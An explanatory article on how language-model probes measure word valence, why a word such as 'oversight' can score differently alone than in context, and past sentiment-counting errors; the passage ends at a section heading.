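# Why a word's measured sentiment can reverse between isolation and context in language-model probing

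## Valence, hidden states and probes

Valence is how positive (pleasant) or negative (unpleasant) something is. Psychologists have measured the valence of words since the 1950s by asking people. Researchers can now take a comparable measurement inside a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by examining the numbers it computes while processing a word. The result depends on the surrounding text, so a word can score as negative on its own and positive in a passage that makes its meaning clear, or the reverse.

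In AI safety, "oversight" means supervision, as in "human oversight of AI", but in much everyday writing it means a careless mistake, as in "the bill went unpaid due to an oversight". Suppose a researcher gets a valence score of −0.4 when a model is given the word alone, and +0.3 when the word appears in a passage about people supervising AI systems (both figures are invented). The −0.4 comes partly from the "mistake" meaning. If the researcher publishes it as the model's view of supervision, readers may conclude that the model associates supervision with something bad, even though the score was positive when the context made that meaning clear.

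A bare-word test measures a word by itself, or without a sentence that makes its meaning clear. A contextual test measures the same word in text that makes its meaning clear.

### From tokens to hidden states

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and stores a starting vector, a list of numbers, for each one. RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, has 50,265 tokens in its vocabulary and 768 numbers in each vector. The starting vector for "bank" is the same in a text about rivers as in a text about loans.

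The model then passes the text through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention brings information from other tokens into the current token's vector, so the vector comes to depend on context. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025) describes the result as two distinct representations of every word, one that is the same in every context and one specific to the occasion of use.

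A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model holds for one token at one layer while it reads a text. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, write it as $h_j^{(\ell)}$, for token $j$ at layer $\ell$, and use the last token's hidden state when a phrase spans several tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes how hidden states change from layer to layer. At the first layer, the hidden state holds little more than the identity of the current token. At the last layer, multiplying it by a fixed matrix scores every vocabulary item as a candidate for the next token.

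Most current chatbots use models in which the hidden state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If a text begins "Oversight of AI by humans", the hidden state at "Oversight" is the same as if the text had stopped at that word. Later words can therefore settle the meaning for a human reader without changing the hidden state measured there.

### How people rate valence

In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues asked people to place words between pairs of opposites such as heavy and light or good and bad. Three dimensions accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. The good–bad dimension corresponds to what psychologists now call valence, and the other two correspond to arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (controlled to in control). A later list, the Affective Norms for English Words, gave ratings for 1,034 words. According to *Relations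 of social cognition with affective states*, its raters marked valence on a row of pictures running from a smiling figure to a frowning one.

Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013), in *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, extended the coverage to most well-known English content words. (A lemma is a word's dictionary form.) They recruited US residents online and gave each a list of about 350 words, starting with ten calibration words that showed the range, from "jail" to "free". They asked raters to report how they felt while reading each word, from 1 for happy to 9 for unhappy, and to give their "first and immediate reaction". Raters took about 14 minutes per list on average, or under three seconds a word. Warriner and colleagues then reversed the scale so that high numbers mean pleasant. They also reversed the 9 percent of submissions that ran opposite to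 everyone else's, such as those in which "jail" made the rater very happy. Most words received between 18 and 30 ratings.

The average valence ratings are fairly stable. When Warriner and colleagues split the ratings in half and compared the two sets of averages, the correlation was .914. But the ratings apply to the written word rather than to a particular meaning. The instructions gave no guidance on words with several meanings, so each rater used whichever one came to mind.

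A larger list, *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025), does give such guidance. It covers 55,001 English words and phrases. Raters chose among seven options, from "very negative feelings" (−3) to "very positive feelings" (3), for what a term "is often associated with", and Mohammad rescaled the averages to run from −1 to 1. Mohammad told raters to consider the predominant sense of an ambiguous word. His warning about specialised domains fits "oversight" well: a term's dominant sense there may differ from its dominant sense in general usage, and users of the list should then update or remove its entry.

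Valence measurements in models are usually judged against human ratings, and by that standard some valence is present before any layer has run. Grindrod and Grindrod sorted RoBERTa's starting vectors into 200 clusters by proximity and compared the clusters with the ratings of Warriner and colleagues. In 27 clusters, the ratings were distributed in a way that random draws would almost never produce. One of these clusters centres on words such as "horrible", "ridiculous" and "disgusting", and 270 of its 340 rated words (79 percent) are rated below 4 on the nine-point scale, compared with 18 percent of rated words in the whole vocabulary.

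The layers then add to the valence information in the starting vectors. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, studied six versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, following a procedure first used on Claude. He built a vector for each of 171 emotions by averaging over short stories about that emotion, and found the main axis along which the vectors differ. For the 45 emotions with human ratings, position on that axis correlated with rated valence at .48 to .51 when he used starting vectors alone, and at .71 to .78 about two thirds of the way through the layers.

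### Four ways to score a word

The most direct method is to ask the model for a rating. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, did this with ten openly available models. For valence, they used one prompt to ask how positive a word is and another to ask how negative it is, each from 0 to 3. Subtracting the second answer from the first gives a score between −3 and 3. The models agreed closely. Only 4.8 percent of the variation in valence ratings came from model-specific responses to particular words, the lowest share among the 14 properties tested. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it measures only output, which training shapes. Tang and colleagues turned to hidden states because models decline to answer some questions, such as which of two ethnic groups is more positive.

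Reading hidden states requires a probe, which is a simple measurement that reads a property off them. It is often a single direction in the space of hidden states. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) gives examples of properties that researchers have read this way, including whether a sentence is about France and whether a model is about to refuse a request. A valence direction is the direction along which positive and negative material separate. The easiest way to build one is as a difference of means:

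$$v = \bar h_+ - \bar h_-$$

Here $\bar h_+$ is the average hidden state over a set of positive texts and $\bar h_-$ is the average over negative ones. The score of a word $w$ is the projection of its hidden state $h_w$ onto that direction:

$$s(w) = \frac{h_w \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The dot product multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results, and $\lVert v \rVert$ is the length of $v$. Take a toy model with two numbers per hidden state, where positive texts average (2, 3) and negative texts average (−1, −1). Subtracting the negative average from the positive one gives the direction (3, 4), which has length 5. If the hidden state for "oversight" alone is (−2, 1), its score is (−6 + 4)/5 = −0.4. If its hidden state in a passage about supervision is (0.5, 0), its score is 1.5/5 = +0.3. These are the invented scores from the opening example. A positive score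 means "on the pleasant side" only if zero is a sensible midpoint, and the formula doesn't guarantee that it is.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, give a full recipe. They had Claude write 224 short first-person passages about positive states such as relief and serenity, 224 about negative states such as dread, and 96 neutral ones. They averaged the hidden states within each passage, then across passages, and took the difference. Next they removed from it the ten directions along which the neutral passages varied most:

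$$v = (I - U^{\mathsf T} U)(\bar h_+ - \bar h_-)$$

The rows of $U$ are those ten directions and $I$ is the identity matrix, so the first bracket removes the part of the difference that lies along them. This is meant to remove variation that also occurs in emotionally neutral text. For the starting vectors of the four smaller Gemma models, this kind of cleaning raised Hollowell's correlation with human valence ratings from below .08 to about .5. Berg and Kaiser built their direction for steering, which means adding it to a model's hidden states while the model runs, but the same vector can score a word.

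*Nine Emotion Centroids* finds the valence direction differently, arguing that fitting one direction to positive and negative labels mixes valence with arousal. It averages hidden states within each of nine emotion categories and takes the direction along which the nine averages spread most. This procedure doesn't determine which end is positive, so someone has to set the sign by checking where the happy material falls.

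Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023), in *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, trained a classifier to separate 25 pleasant words ("caress", "freedom", "sunrise") from 25 unpleasant ones ("abuse", "poison", "jail") and used its coefficients as the direction. They then scored 399 other words along this direction and correlated the scores with human ratings at each layer. They fed in every word, in both training and testing, with no surrounding text. In the 24-layer GPT-Neo, the correlation was .31 for the starting vectors, rose to .87 at layer 16 and ended at .81. This is good evidence that a projection can recover how people rate isolated words, but the experiment did not test whether the projection picks up the meaning a researcher has in mind.

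The choice of layer also affects the score, and a layer that works well for one model may not suit another. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-E4B encodes valence in its early layers, while Apertus-8B builds it up through its late layers.

An older method compares the word directly with pleasant and unpleasant words. It comes from the word embedding association test, which Aylin Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017, and it uses cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. With $P$ a set of pleasant words and $N$ a set of unpleasant ones, the core of the score is

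$$s(w) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\cos(h_w, h_p) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N}\cos(h_w, h_n)$$

If every vector has length 1, the association test's formula reduces to the dot product of $h_w$ with a difference of means, which makes it close to a projection. But cosine similarity weights all the numbers in a hidden state alike, and in the upper layers of many models a few very large ones, often unrelated to meaning, dominate the result. In the last layer of GPT-Neo, Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues got a correlation with human ratings of .56 from cosine similarity, against .81 from their learned direction. In the middle layers the two methods performed about equally well. I think the gain comes mostly from learning the direction rather than from projecting. Tang and colleagues found something similar with their own learned probe, which compares two words at a time. Across thirteen models,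 it made 27 percent fewer errors than the association test.

Finally, the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, converts a hidden state into a ranked list of tokens. It multiplies a hidden state from a middle layer by $W_U$, the matrix that the model normally applies only at the end. Hollowell applied a version of it to his emotion vectors. In the smallest Gemma model, the vector for "guilty" gave "himself", "nightmares", "him", "blames" and "blamed". In the largest, it gave "guilt" followed by four unrelated fragments. The vector for "calm" mostly gave generically positive words, so a readout can have the right valence and still miss the meaning.

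The logit lens assumes that a given direction means the same thing at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues devised the Jacobian lens to drop that assumption. For each layer they compute how a small change in the hidden state there would change the final hidden states, at the same token and at later ones, and average the answer over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

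The average runs over prompts, token positions $t$ and positions $t'$ at or after $t$. The norm step rescales the vector as the model would, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top-ranked words are those the hidden state tends to make more likely, now or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues note that the lens covers only single-token words and that its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Either lens produces a list of words, which a researcher still has to rate to get a valence score, for instance by looking them up in one of the human lists.

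### Why researchers test single words

Bare-word tests take little compute because a single word is about the shortest input a model can take, and the same script works for ten words or the whole dictionary. Kriegmair and Wulff covered 107,083 words and collected 74.9 million ratings across their 14 properties. The human lists also rate words one at a time, so a researcher can check a bare-word score against them immediately. No comparable list exists for every sentence in which "oversight" might appear.

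Measuring a word in isolation also avoids having to write a sentence around it, where each choice of wording can change the score. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues faced this problem when they moved from single words to descriptions of a person. Their template combined twelve traits, such as age, height and religion, with two options for each, which produced 4,096 sentences. Testing every order of the traits would have required about 2 trillion sentences, so they used one order that sounded natural and left the effect of word order to future work.

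## A word's usual sentiment and its sentiment in use

A bare-word test measures a word's usual sentiment, the valence it has out of context. Researchers in sentiment analysis, the field that builds software to classify text as positive or negative, call this prior polarity. They call the sentiment a word has in a given sentence its contextual polarity. Polarity is the direction of a sentiment, regardless of its strength. "Trust" has positive prior polarity. It is also positive in "I trust my doctor", but in "the house belongs to a family trust" it names a legal arrangement and is neutral.

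Wilson, Wiebe and Hoffmann (2005), in *Recognizing Contextual Polarity in Phrase-Level Sentiment Analysis*, built a system that first classifies an expression as neutral or polar (positive or negative) in context, then determines the polarity of the polar expressions. This allows for words that usually carry strong sentiment but are neutral in use, such as "oversight" in "The Subcommittee on Oversight meets on Tuesday". A researcher who checks only for scores that switch from negative to positive would miss a score that moves to zero.

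People agree about the usual sentiment of many words. In *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity*, Öhman and Mohammad (2026) report labels from 23 people who judged 41 isolated words as positive, negative, both or neither. Everyone who rated "hope" called it positive, and everyone who rated "murder" called it negative. They disagreed about "bear", which can mean an animal or "to endure": 34.8 percent chose negative, 30.4 percent both, 26.1 percent neither and 8.7 percent positive.

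### Five ways context changes a reading

Öhman and Mohammad distinguish five kinds of context effect. The sentences below are invented illustrations of them.

The most obvious way context can reverse a word's sentiment is by selecting a different sense of the word. For example, "oversight" means a mistake in "an oversight left forty people unpaid" and supervision in "oversight of the payroll passed to an outside auditor", so its valence in the first is no evidence about its valence in the second.

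Context can also change how people evaluate the thing a word names without changing the word's meaning. In both "The inspectors' oversight kept the reactor safe" and "The inspectors' oversight buried the project in paperwork," "oversight" means supervision, but it is presented as good in the first sentence and bad in the second. Even if a contextual test makes the sense of "oversight" clear, the measured sentiment could therefore be positive or negative, depending on which sentence the researcher wrote.

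Sometimes a word's sentiment depends on the surrounding event. "Escape" means getting out in both "the hostages' escape" and "the escape of toxic gas", but its sentiment differs because of who or what got out. When the 23 raters saw "escape" alone, 43.5 percent chose "both", 26.1 percent "positive" and 21.7 percent "negative". This case is hard to separate from re-evaluation, since people usually re-evaluate something because the events around it differ.

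A single use of a word can carry mixed feelings, as in "her daughter's graduation made her proud and left the house empty". This is fairly common in ordinary writing. Öhman and Mohammad examined GoEmotions, a collection of 58,009 Reddit comments that annotators could label with several of 27 emotions. In 16.3 percent of the 35,994 judgments that named more than one emotion, the same annotator chose both an emotion classed as positive in the dataset and one classed as negative. The share was still 15.1 percent for one-sentence comments. A score on a single valence direction cannot represent this mix, because a word with strong positive and negative associations can score near zero, just as a word with no associations can.

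Finally, a word's sentiment can depend on register, the level of formality of the language. "Sick" is negative in "a sick child" but positive in the slang phrase "a sick guitar solo". A dictionary may list the slang use as a separate sense, so register overlaps with choice of sense. With register, though, the setting can determine the meaning even when the sentence doesn't. For example, "that was sick" is praise at a concert but probably not in a hospital.

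### The same readers, with and without a sentence

Öhman and Mohammad measured how much context changes people's judgments by having each participant rate the same words alone and in sentences. They picked 50 English words, using existing rating lists and words on which earlier raters had disagreed, and wrote two short sentences for each. For 46 of the words, the sentences were meant to change the reading in one of the five ways. The other four words were stability controls, whose sentences were meant to preserve each word's reading in isolation. The controls matter because people don't always give the same answer twice, even when nothing relevant has changed.

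Participants labelled each word positive, negative, both or neither. They were told to rate the highlighted word rather than the overall mood of the sentence, and to choose "both" only if both kinds of association were present, not because they were unsure. They also placed one to eight points on a wheel of emotions, where the angle represented the kind of emotion and the distance from the centre its intensity.

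Öhman and Mohammad assigned 35 university students to the main version of the experiment. Each student judged a word alone first, then completed at least eight other trials before judging it in a sentence. Eight students finished all 150 trials, but 29 contributed at least one pair of judgments of the same word, first alone and later in context, for a total of 1,617 pairs.

The label changed in 56.8 percent of all pairs, including 19.9 percent of those for the stability controls. The rate for the other 46 words was around 60 percent.

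| What the context changed | Words | Pairs with a changed label |
|---|---|---|
| The event | 6 | 68.8% |
| The sense of the word | 13 | 66.9% |
| The evaluation of the thing named | 17 | 62.4% |
| Register | 2 | 55.2% |
| Mixed feelings | 8 | 44.5% |
| Nothing (stability controls) | 4 | 19.9% |

The groups are too small and too different for their exact order to mean much, but re-evaluation changed labels nearly as often as choice of sense did. This suggests that clarifying that "oversight" means supervision would remove one source of variation but leave another about as large.

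The main effect of context was to resolve ambivalence. Students labelled 23.2 percent of words "both" in isolation, but only 8.9 percent in context. Of the words they labelled "both" in isolation, 13.9 percent kept that label in context, while similar shares became positive (39.2 percent) and negative (34.9 percent).

The points on the wheel show the same thing in finer detail. If a student places $k$ points $p_1, \dots, p_k$ on a wheel of radius 1, their average position is $\mu$, their mean intensity is $I$, and their coherence is $C$:

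$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i, \qquad I = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \lVert p_i \rVert, \qquad C = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{I}$$

If a student places two points for a word, each 0.8 from the centre and in opposite directions, mean intensity is 0.8, but the points average to the centre, so coherence is 0. If the student then sees the word in a sentence and keeps only one point, intensity stays at 0.8 and coherence rises to 1. In the experiment, coherence rose by .069 from isolation to context while mean intensity did not change (the difference was .000), so sentences made associations more one-sided but not stronger.

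The wheel is noisier than the four labels, so the labels are better evidence. The average position on the wheel moved by .443 of the radius when a word appeared in context, but it also moved by .346 for the stability controls. The strongest emotion changed in 70.4 percent of all pairs and in 55.3 percent of the control pairs. Apparently, most of the movement on the wheel would have happened anyway.

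Even the label figures need care. Öhman and Mohammad chose words that looked sensitive to context, so 56.8 percent is not an estimate for English vocabulary in general, where words such as "murder" probably change far less. The 19.9 percent baseline comes from four words. Students also always saw the isolated word first. Öhman and Mohammad left out the reverse order because a student who had just read a sentence might carry its meaning over to the bare word, but this means some of the change could come from seeing a word for the second time. The controls have the same problem, so the gap between 56.8 and 19.9 percent is more trustworthy than either number alone.

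The changed labels also include moves that are not reversals, such as from "both" to "positive" or from "neither" to "negative". The published percentages give a rough upper limit on reversals. If 23.2 percent of isolated judgments were "both" and 86.1 percent of those changed, they account for about 20 of the 56.8 percentage points of changed labels. Moves into "both" from other labels account for about 6 more. That leaves at most about 31 percent of pairs that could have switched between positive and negative, and the true figure must be lower because the 31 percent also includes moves to or from "neither".

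### When counting words misled researchers

Before language models took over much of the work, researchers often measured sentiment in large collections of text by counting how often each text used words from a list of positive or negative words. This method gives every occurrence of a word its usual sentiment, whatever the sentence around it. The resulting errors are often small or cancel out, but three well-documented cases had large errors that didn't cancel out, each for a different reason.

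#### Pager messages on September 11

In 2010 the psychologists Mitja Back, Albrecht Küfner and Boris Egloff published an analysis of pager messages that Americans received on September 11, 2001. WikiLeaks had released transcripts of more than 500,000 of them. The psychologists used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts words from fixed lists for categories such as sadness, anxiety and anger. The anger words included "hate" and "annoyed", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Text Messages Reveal the Emotional Timeline of September 11, 2001*. Anger words became more frequent as the day went on, and the psychologists concluded that people had grown steadily angrier.

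Cynthia Pury, a psychologist who studies courage, downloaded the same messages to look for signs of it. LIWC reports only totals, but she opened the messages in Excel, which shows one per line. The Association for Psychological Science's *On 9/11, Americans may not have been as angry as you thought* recounts that she quickly noticed a single message repeated thousands of times. It was an automatic alert that a computer needed a reboot, and it contained the word "CRITICAL". The word means "urgent" in a server alert, but LIWC's anger list included it because people also use it to mean "disparaging".

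Pury (2011), in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, then searched 280,074 messages for every word on the anger list. She found 16,624 occurrences, of which 5,974 (35.9 percent) came from these alerts, all sent to one pager. The alerts began at 11:42 a.m. and had levelled off at about 46 every five minutes by 3:30 p.m. Total message traffic fell from the afternoon on, so the alerts made up a growing share of it.

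The alerts distorted the trend because of when they arrived. If they had arrived at a constant rate among a constant number of messages, they would have raised the anger count all day without changing the trend. The correlation between time of day and anger words per message was .84 with the alerts and .20 without them. Without the alerts, anger words per message still roughly doubled after the first attack, from .019 to .039, but there was no clear rise after that.

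Back and his colleagues replied four days after Pury's letter appeared, and the journal published their response as *Automatic or the people?* (Back, Küfner and Egloff, 2011). They accepted that the alerts had distorted the result for anger but said the results for sadness and anxiety still stood, as Miller-McCune reported in *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed*.

#### Happy words in unhappy counties

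The pager error came from one technical usage in one source, but the next case involves some of the most ordinary words in English. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the language of tweets could stand in for surveys of well-being. It compared over a billion tweets from 1,208 US counties, posted between 2009 and 2015, with 1.73 million responses to a Gallup survey from the same years.

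Life satisfaction tended to be lower in counties where people used more positive words, the opposite of what one would expect. Its correlation with the frequency of words on LIWC's positive list was a modest −.21. The correlation was similar, at −.27, for labMT, a list of valence ratings for about 10,000 frequent words.

Jaidka and colleagues traced the problem by correlating how often each word was used with counties' happiness in the survey, then picking out the common words whose correlations had the opposite sign from what the word lists predicted. Three of them, "lol", "love" and "good", made up about 25 percent of all uses of words on LIWC's positive list. All three were more common in less happy counties, with correlations of −.27 for "lol", −.23 for "love" and −.13 for "good". Removing these three words changed the list's correlation with happiness from −.13 to +.13. A similar repair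 to LabMT, which also removed a dozen pronouns such as "me" and "you", changed its correlation from −.07 to +.16.

Jaidka and colleagues suggest that "lol" and similar expressions may mark flirting, irony, sarcasm or sympathy as well as amusement. "Love" and "good" often refer to something missing from a person's life, according to Penn Engineering's *Language in Tweets Offers Insight Into Community-level Well-being*. In *Choosing the Right Words*, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) discuss a smaller list of positive words that leaves out many ambiguous ones. This list correlated with well-being in the expected direction, which supports the idea that ambiguity was part of the problem.

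But usage within a sentence is only part of the explanation. The misleading positive words were more common in the South and Southeast, and their frequency varied with income and education. When Jaidka and colleagues controlled for income and education, the correlation between "love" and happiness shrank from −.23 to −.05, while the correlation for "lol" shrank only from −.27 to −.19. Among 2,321 individual Facebook users who had answered the same survey questions, the frequent words did not show the same pattern of wrong signs. Jaidka and colleagues conclude that the errors may come mostly from social and cultural differences between counties. "Love" could be positive in most of the tweets that contain it and still be more common in places where people are less happy.

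The negative words had the same problem in reverse. "Taxes" and "mortgage" have negative ratings as isolated words, but people tweet about them more in richer counties, where more people own homes. Nothing is wrong with any individual tweet, so finding the wrong sign required an outside measure of well-being.

#### Liabilities that are not bad news

Researchers in finance used to gauge the tone of company reports by counting negative words, often with a list from the general-purpose Harvard Dictionary. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, tested that list on a large sample of the annual reports (10-Ks) that US companies filed with the financial regulator from 1994 to 2008. Almost three quarters of what the list counted as negative was not negative in a financial context.

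An earlier version of their abstract, on the site of NDIGI at the University of Notre Dame, names some of the words: "tax", "board", "foreign", "vice" and "liability". Calling a colleague a liability is an insult, but in accounting a liability is an amount that a company owes, and every company has some. "Vice" means a moral failing in general English, but in a company report it is part of the job title "vice president", so a firm could look more pessimistic just because it lists more vice presidents.

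Loughran and McDonald found the error by comparing the words the dictionary counted with their usual meanings in financial writing. They then made a new negative list for finance, along with five other lists. This is probably the closest of the three cases to "oversight" in AI safety, because a whole field constantly used the words in another sense. The meanings on the Harvard list were correct for everyday English, and there was no faulty data source to remove, as there was in the pager case.

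A specialised list can also go out of date. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* reports that the negative words on Loughran and McDonald's list have become less negative over time.

### Neutral posts and language models

Language models process the whole sentence, unlike word counts, but they can still misjudge its sentiment. In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) found that five models often classified neutral posts as positive or negative, and that the errors were related to the kinds of words in the post. The researchers call this polarity association bias.

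In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 classified "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow" as negative, with the explanation that the writer was not looking forward to the working week. In another, it classified a headline about "courageous Americans" resisting media pressure to be thin as positive, because courage is a positive trait. The sentence about Monday contains no criticism of work, but the word "surprised" could reasonably make a reader doubt that it is neutral.

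For the main test, Chen and colleagues collected 12,748 Reddit comments from GoEmotions and 7,323 tweets, all of which human annotators had marked as neutral. They asked each model whether a post was negative, neutral or positive, using six versions of the question that differed in wording and in the order of the options. Any answer other than neutral counted as an error. They compared the models with a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained to classify the sentiment of tweets.

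| Model | Tweets called positive | Tweets called negative | Comments called positive | Comments called negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on tweets | 14.3% | 13.0% | 14.0% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 29.1% | 33.3% | 17.1% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2% | 26.5% | 26.1% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 39.6% | 39.1% | 10.6% | 80.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 63.5% | 21.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.7% | 35.5% | 25.8% | 60.4% |

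The five chat models made errors on 62.5 to 90.2 percent of the neutral tweets and 71.6 to 91.3 percent of the neutral comments. These rates varied only modestly when the question changed, with a standard deviation of about four to six percentage points. In a separate test on 3,000 tweets, GPT-4 did much better on positive and negative tweets, with F1 scores of .78 and .79, than on neutral ones, where it scored .54. The F1 score combines the share of a class's tweets that the model finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct.

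To connect the errors to words, Chen and colleagues returned to LIWC and used 24 of its categories, such as family, work, leisure and money. Each post got a score for each category, equal to the percentage of its words that belonged to it:

$$s_d = 100 \cdot \frac{C_d}{N}$$

Here $C_d$ is the number of words from category $d$ and $N$ is the total number of words, so a ten-word post with one work-related word scores 10 for work. Chen and colleagues left out posts that scored zero, grouped the rest by similar score, and computed each group's error rate. They then assigned each post its group's error rate and correlated those rates with the scores. Among the neutral tweets, leisure scores correlated at .74 with Gemma's rate of wrongly positive answers. Among the comments, work scores correlated at .77 with DeepSeek's rate of wrongly negative answers, the result that gives the paper its title.

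Giving each post its group's error rate tends to make these correlations larger, because it removes all the variation in error between posts in the same group. A value of .77 therefore does not mean that one could predict DeepSeek's answer to an individual comment from its number of work words. Chen and colleagues also point out that their correlations don't establish that the words cause the errors.

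The direction of the errors is hard to explain by words alone. The chat models mostly leaned positive on tweets, but all five leaned negative on Reddit comments. Chen and colleagues suggest that the mix of words is responsible, since the comments contain fewer words about leisure and the future and more about money and the present. The comments contain about twice as many negative-emotion words as the tweets (3.0 per hundred words, compared with 1.4), but they also contain more positive-emotion words (3.2 compared with 2.2), which should have pushed the answers toward positive.

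Another possibility is that the models' threshold for "neutral" differed from the annotators'. RoBERTa was trained on tweets labeled by people, and it misclassified 27.3 percent of the neutral tweets. On the Reddit comments, which different annotators labeled under different instructions, its error rate was 57.2 percent. Chen and colleagues interpret the increase as an old bias reappearing on unfamiliar text. It could equally reflect a difference in what the two groups of annotators counted as neutral. A model that labels mild annoyance as negative will make many errors on these comments, even if no particular word causes them.

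All five chat models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer models may well have lower error rates. GPT-4-turbo made fewer errors than GPT-3.5-turbo on both the tweets (62.5 percent compared with 85.4 percent) and the comments (71.6 percent compared with 75.5 percent), although Chen and colleagues saw no clear weakening of its correlations with word categories. A word's usual sentiment can still affect a model's answer when the word appears in a sentence that human readers find neutral. For bare-word testing, this finding should hold up better than the specific error rates.

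## Why a bare word carries its everyday meanings inside a language model

A language model given a single word can only use what it learned about that word in training, including the word's usual sentiment. In a sentence, the surrounding words also affect what the model computes and can outweigh that sentiment.

### What the model has to work with

When the input is "oversight", the tokenizer turns it into one token or a few, and the model looks up a starting vector for each. Training adjusted each vector slightly every time its token appeared, whichever sense the writer meant. A newspaper's apology for an oversight and a law setting up an oversight board both changed the same vectors.

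Aina, Gulordava and Boleda (2019), in *Putting words in context*, measured how far later layers move away from this mixture. They used an LSTM, an older type of network, and sentences for which people had suggested substitutes for one word. For "show" in a sentence about television, people suggested "program" and "series". The researchers represented the word's meaning in each sentence by averaging the substitutes' starting vectors. From the first layer's hidden states, a small trained network recovered the word's own starting vector well (cosine similarity .84) and the meaning in context less well (.61). The meaning in context was harder to recover when it lay far from the starting vector, as less frequent senses tend to. For "company" in "we needed other company than our own", people suggested "friend" and "visitor", but the recovered vector was closest to "firm" and "corporation". Current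 models surely do better on such sentences, but a bare word gives them no context to use.

The hidden state also reflects what tends to come next, because most current models learn by predicting the next token. If $k$ runs over the senses of a word $w$, the best possible prediction from the word alone is a mixture:

$$P(\text{next} \mid w) = \sum_k P(k \mid w)\,P(\text{next} \mid w, k)$$

After "oversight", likely continuations include "committee" and "board" if the word means supervision, and "on our part" if it means a mistake. The hidden state has to support all of these continuations at once.

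Set phrases also affect how a model processes a bare word. "Honest" names a virtue, but people often write "to be honest" just before a complaint, as in "To be honest, the food was cold." When the input is only "honest", nothing shows whether "to be" came before it, so the model's predictions must give some probability to a complaint. "Due to an oversight" could affect "oversight" similarly, since an account of what went wrong usually follows. Both phrases are illustrations, and measurements would be needed to determine how far either one moves a valence score.

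The proportions of meanings in this mixture may also differ from those in ordinary writing, because when a word is the whole input, the relevant texts are those that begin with it. A document that begins with "Oversight" may well be a committee's web page, whereas in an apology the word more often appears mid-sentence. Capitalising the word in a test could therefore change the mixture.

### The average of the senses

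The simplest model of a bare-word score is an average of the word's scores in each sense, weighted by how often people use that sense:

$$s(w) = \sum_k p_k\, s_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the word's uses that have sense $k$, and $s_k$ is the score in that sense. Take some invented numbers for "oversight", separate from the two scores in the opening example. The mistake sense has a share of 0.7 and a score of −0.6, and the supervision sense has a share of 0.3 and a score of +0.4:

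$$s = 0.7 \times (-0.6) + 0.3 \times 0.4 = -0.42 + 0.12 = -0.30$$

The word scores −0.30 although the sense that an AI safety researcher cares about scores +0.4. To see when the sign turns, let $p$ be the share of the mistake sense:

$$s = -0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 - p$$

The score is negative when $p$ is above 0.4. At $p = 0.45$ it would be −0.05, even though most uses of the word would mean supervision, because the mistake sense has a score further from zero. Two models could therefore give "oversight" opposite signs while scoring the supervision sense identically, if one of them had learned from more legal and government text.

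This example is made up. No paper seems to report an alignment term whose valence score changed sign between a bare-word test and a contextual one, and the 0.7 is not a count from any collection of text.

The formula does have a mathematical basis for one kind of vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied methods such as GloVe, which give each word a single fixed vector learned from the words that appear near it. They proved that, under a simplified model of how topics drift through a text, the vector of a word with two senses is approximately

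$$v_w \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\,v_1 + \frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\,v_2$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ count the occurrences of each sense, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the vectors the senses would have had as separate words. The proof rests on the fact that, in this model, a word's vector is a transformed average of the passages around it. If 70 percent of those passages use one sense, 70 percent of the average comes from that sense. Projection onto a fixed direction preserves weighted averages, so the scores mix in the same proportions as the vectors.

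To test the theorem, Arora and colleagues made artificial ambiguous words. They picked two unrelated words, replaced every occurrence of either with one invented word, trained a vector for it, and compared that vector with the predicted average. The cosine similarity was about .9 when they merged ten pairs, and still .75 to .77 when they merged 30,000 pairs, about 90 percent of the vocabulary. For real ambiguous words, they could check only whether a word's vector lay near some combination of its sense vectors. It did, with a cosine of .72 to .76, but this doesn't show whether the weights match the shares.

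### Why real hidden states can depart from the average

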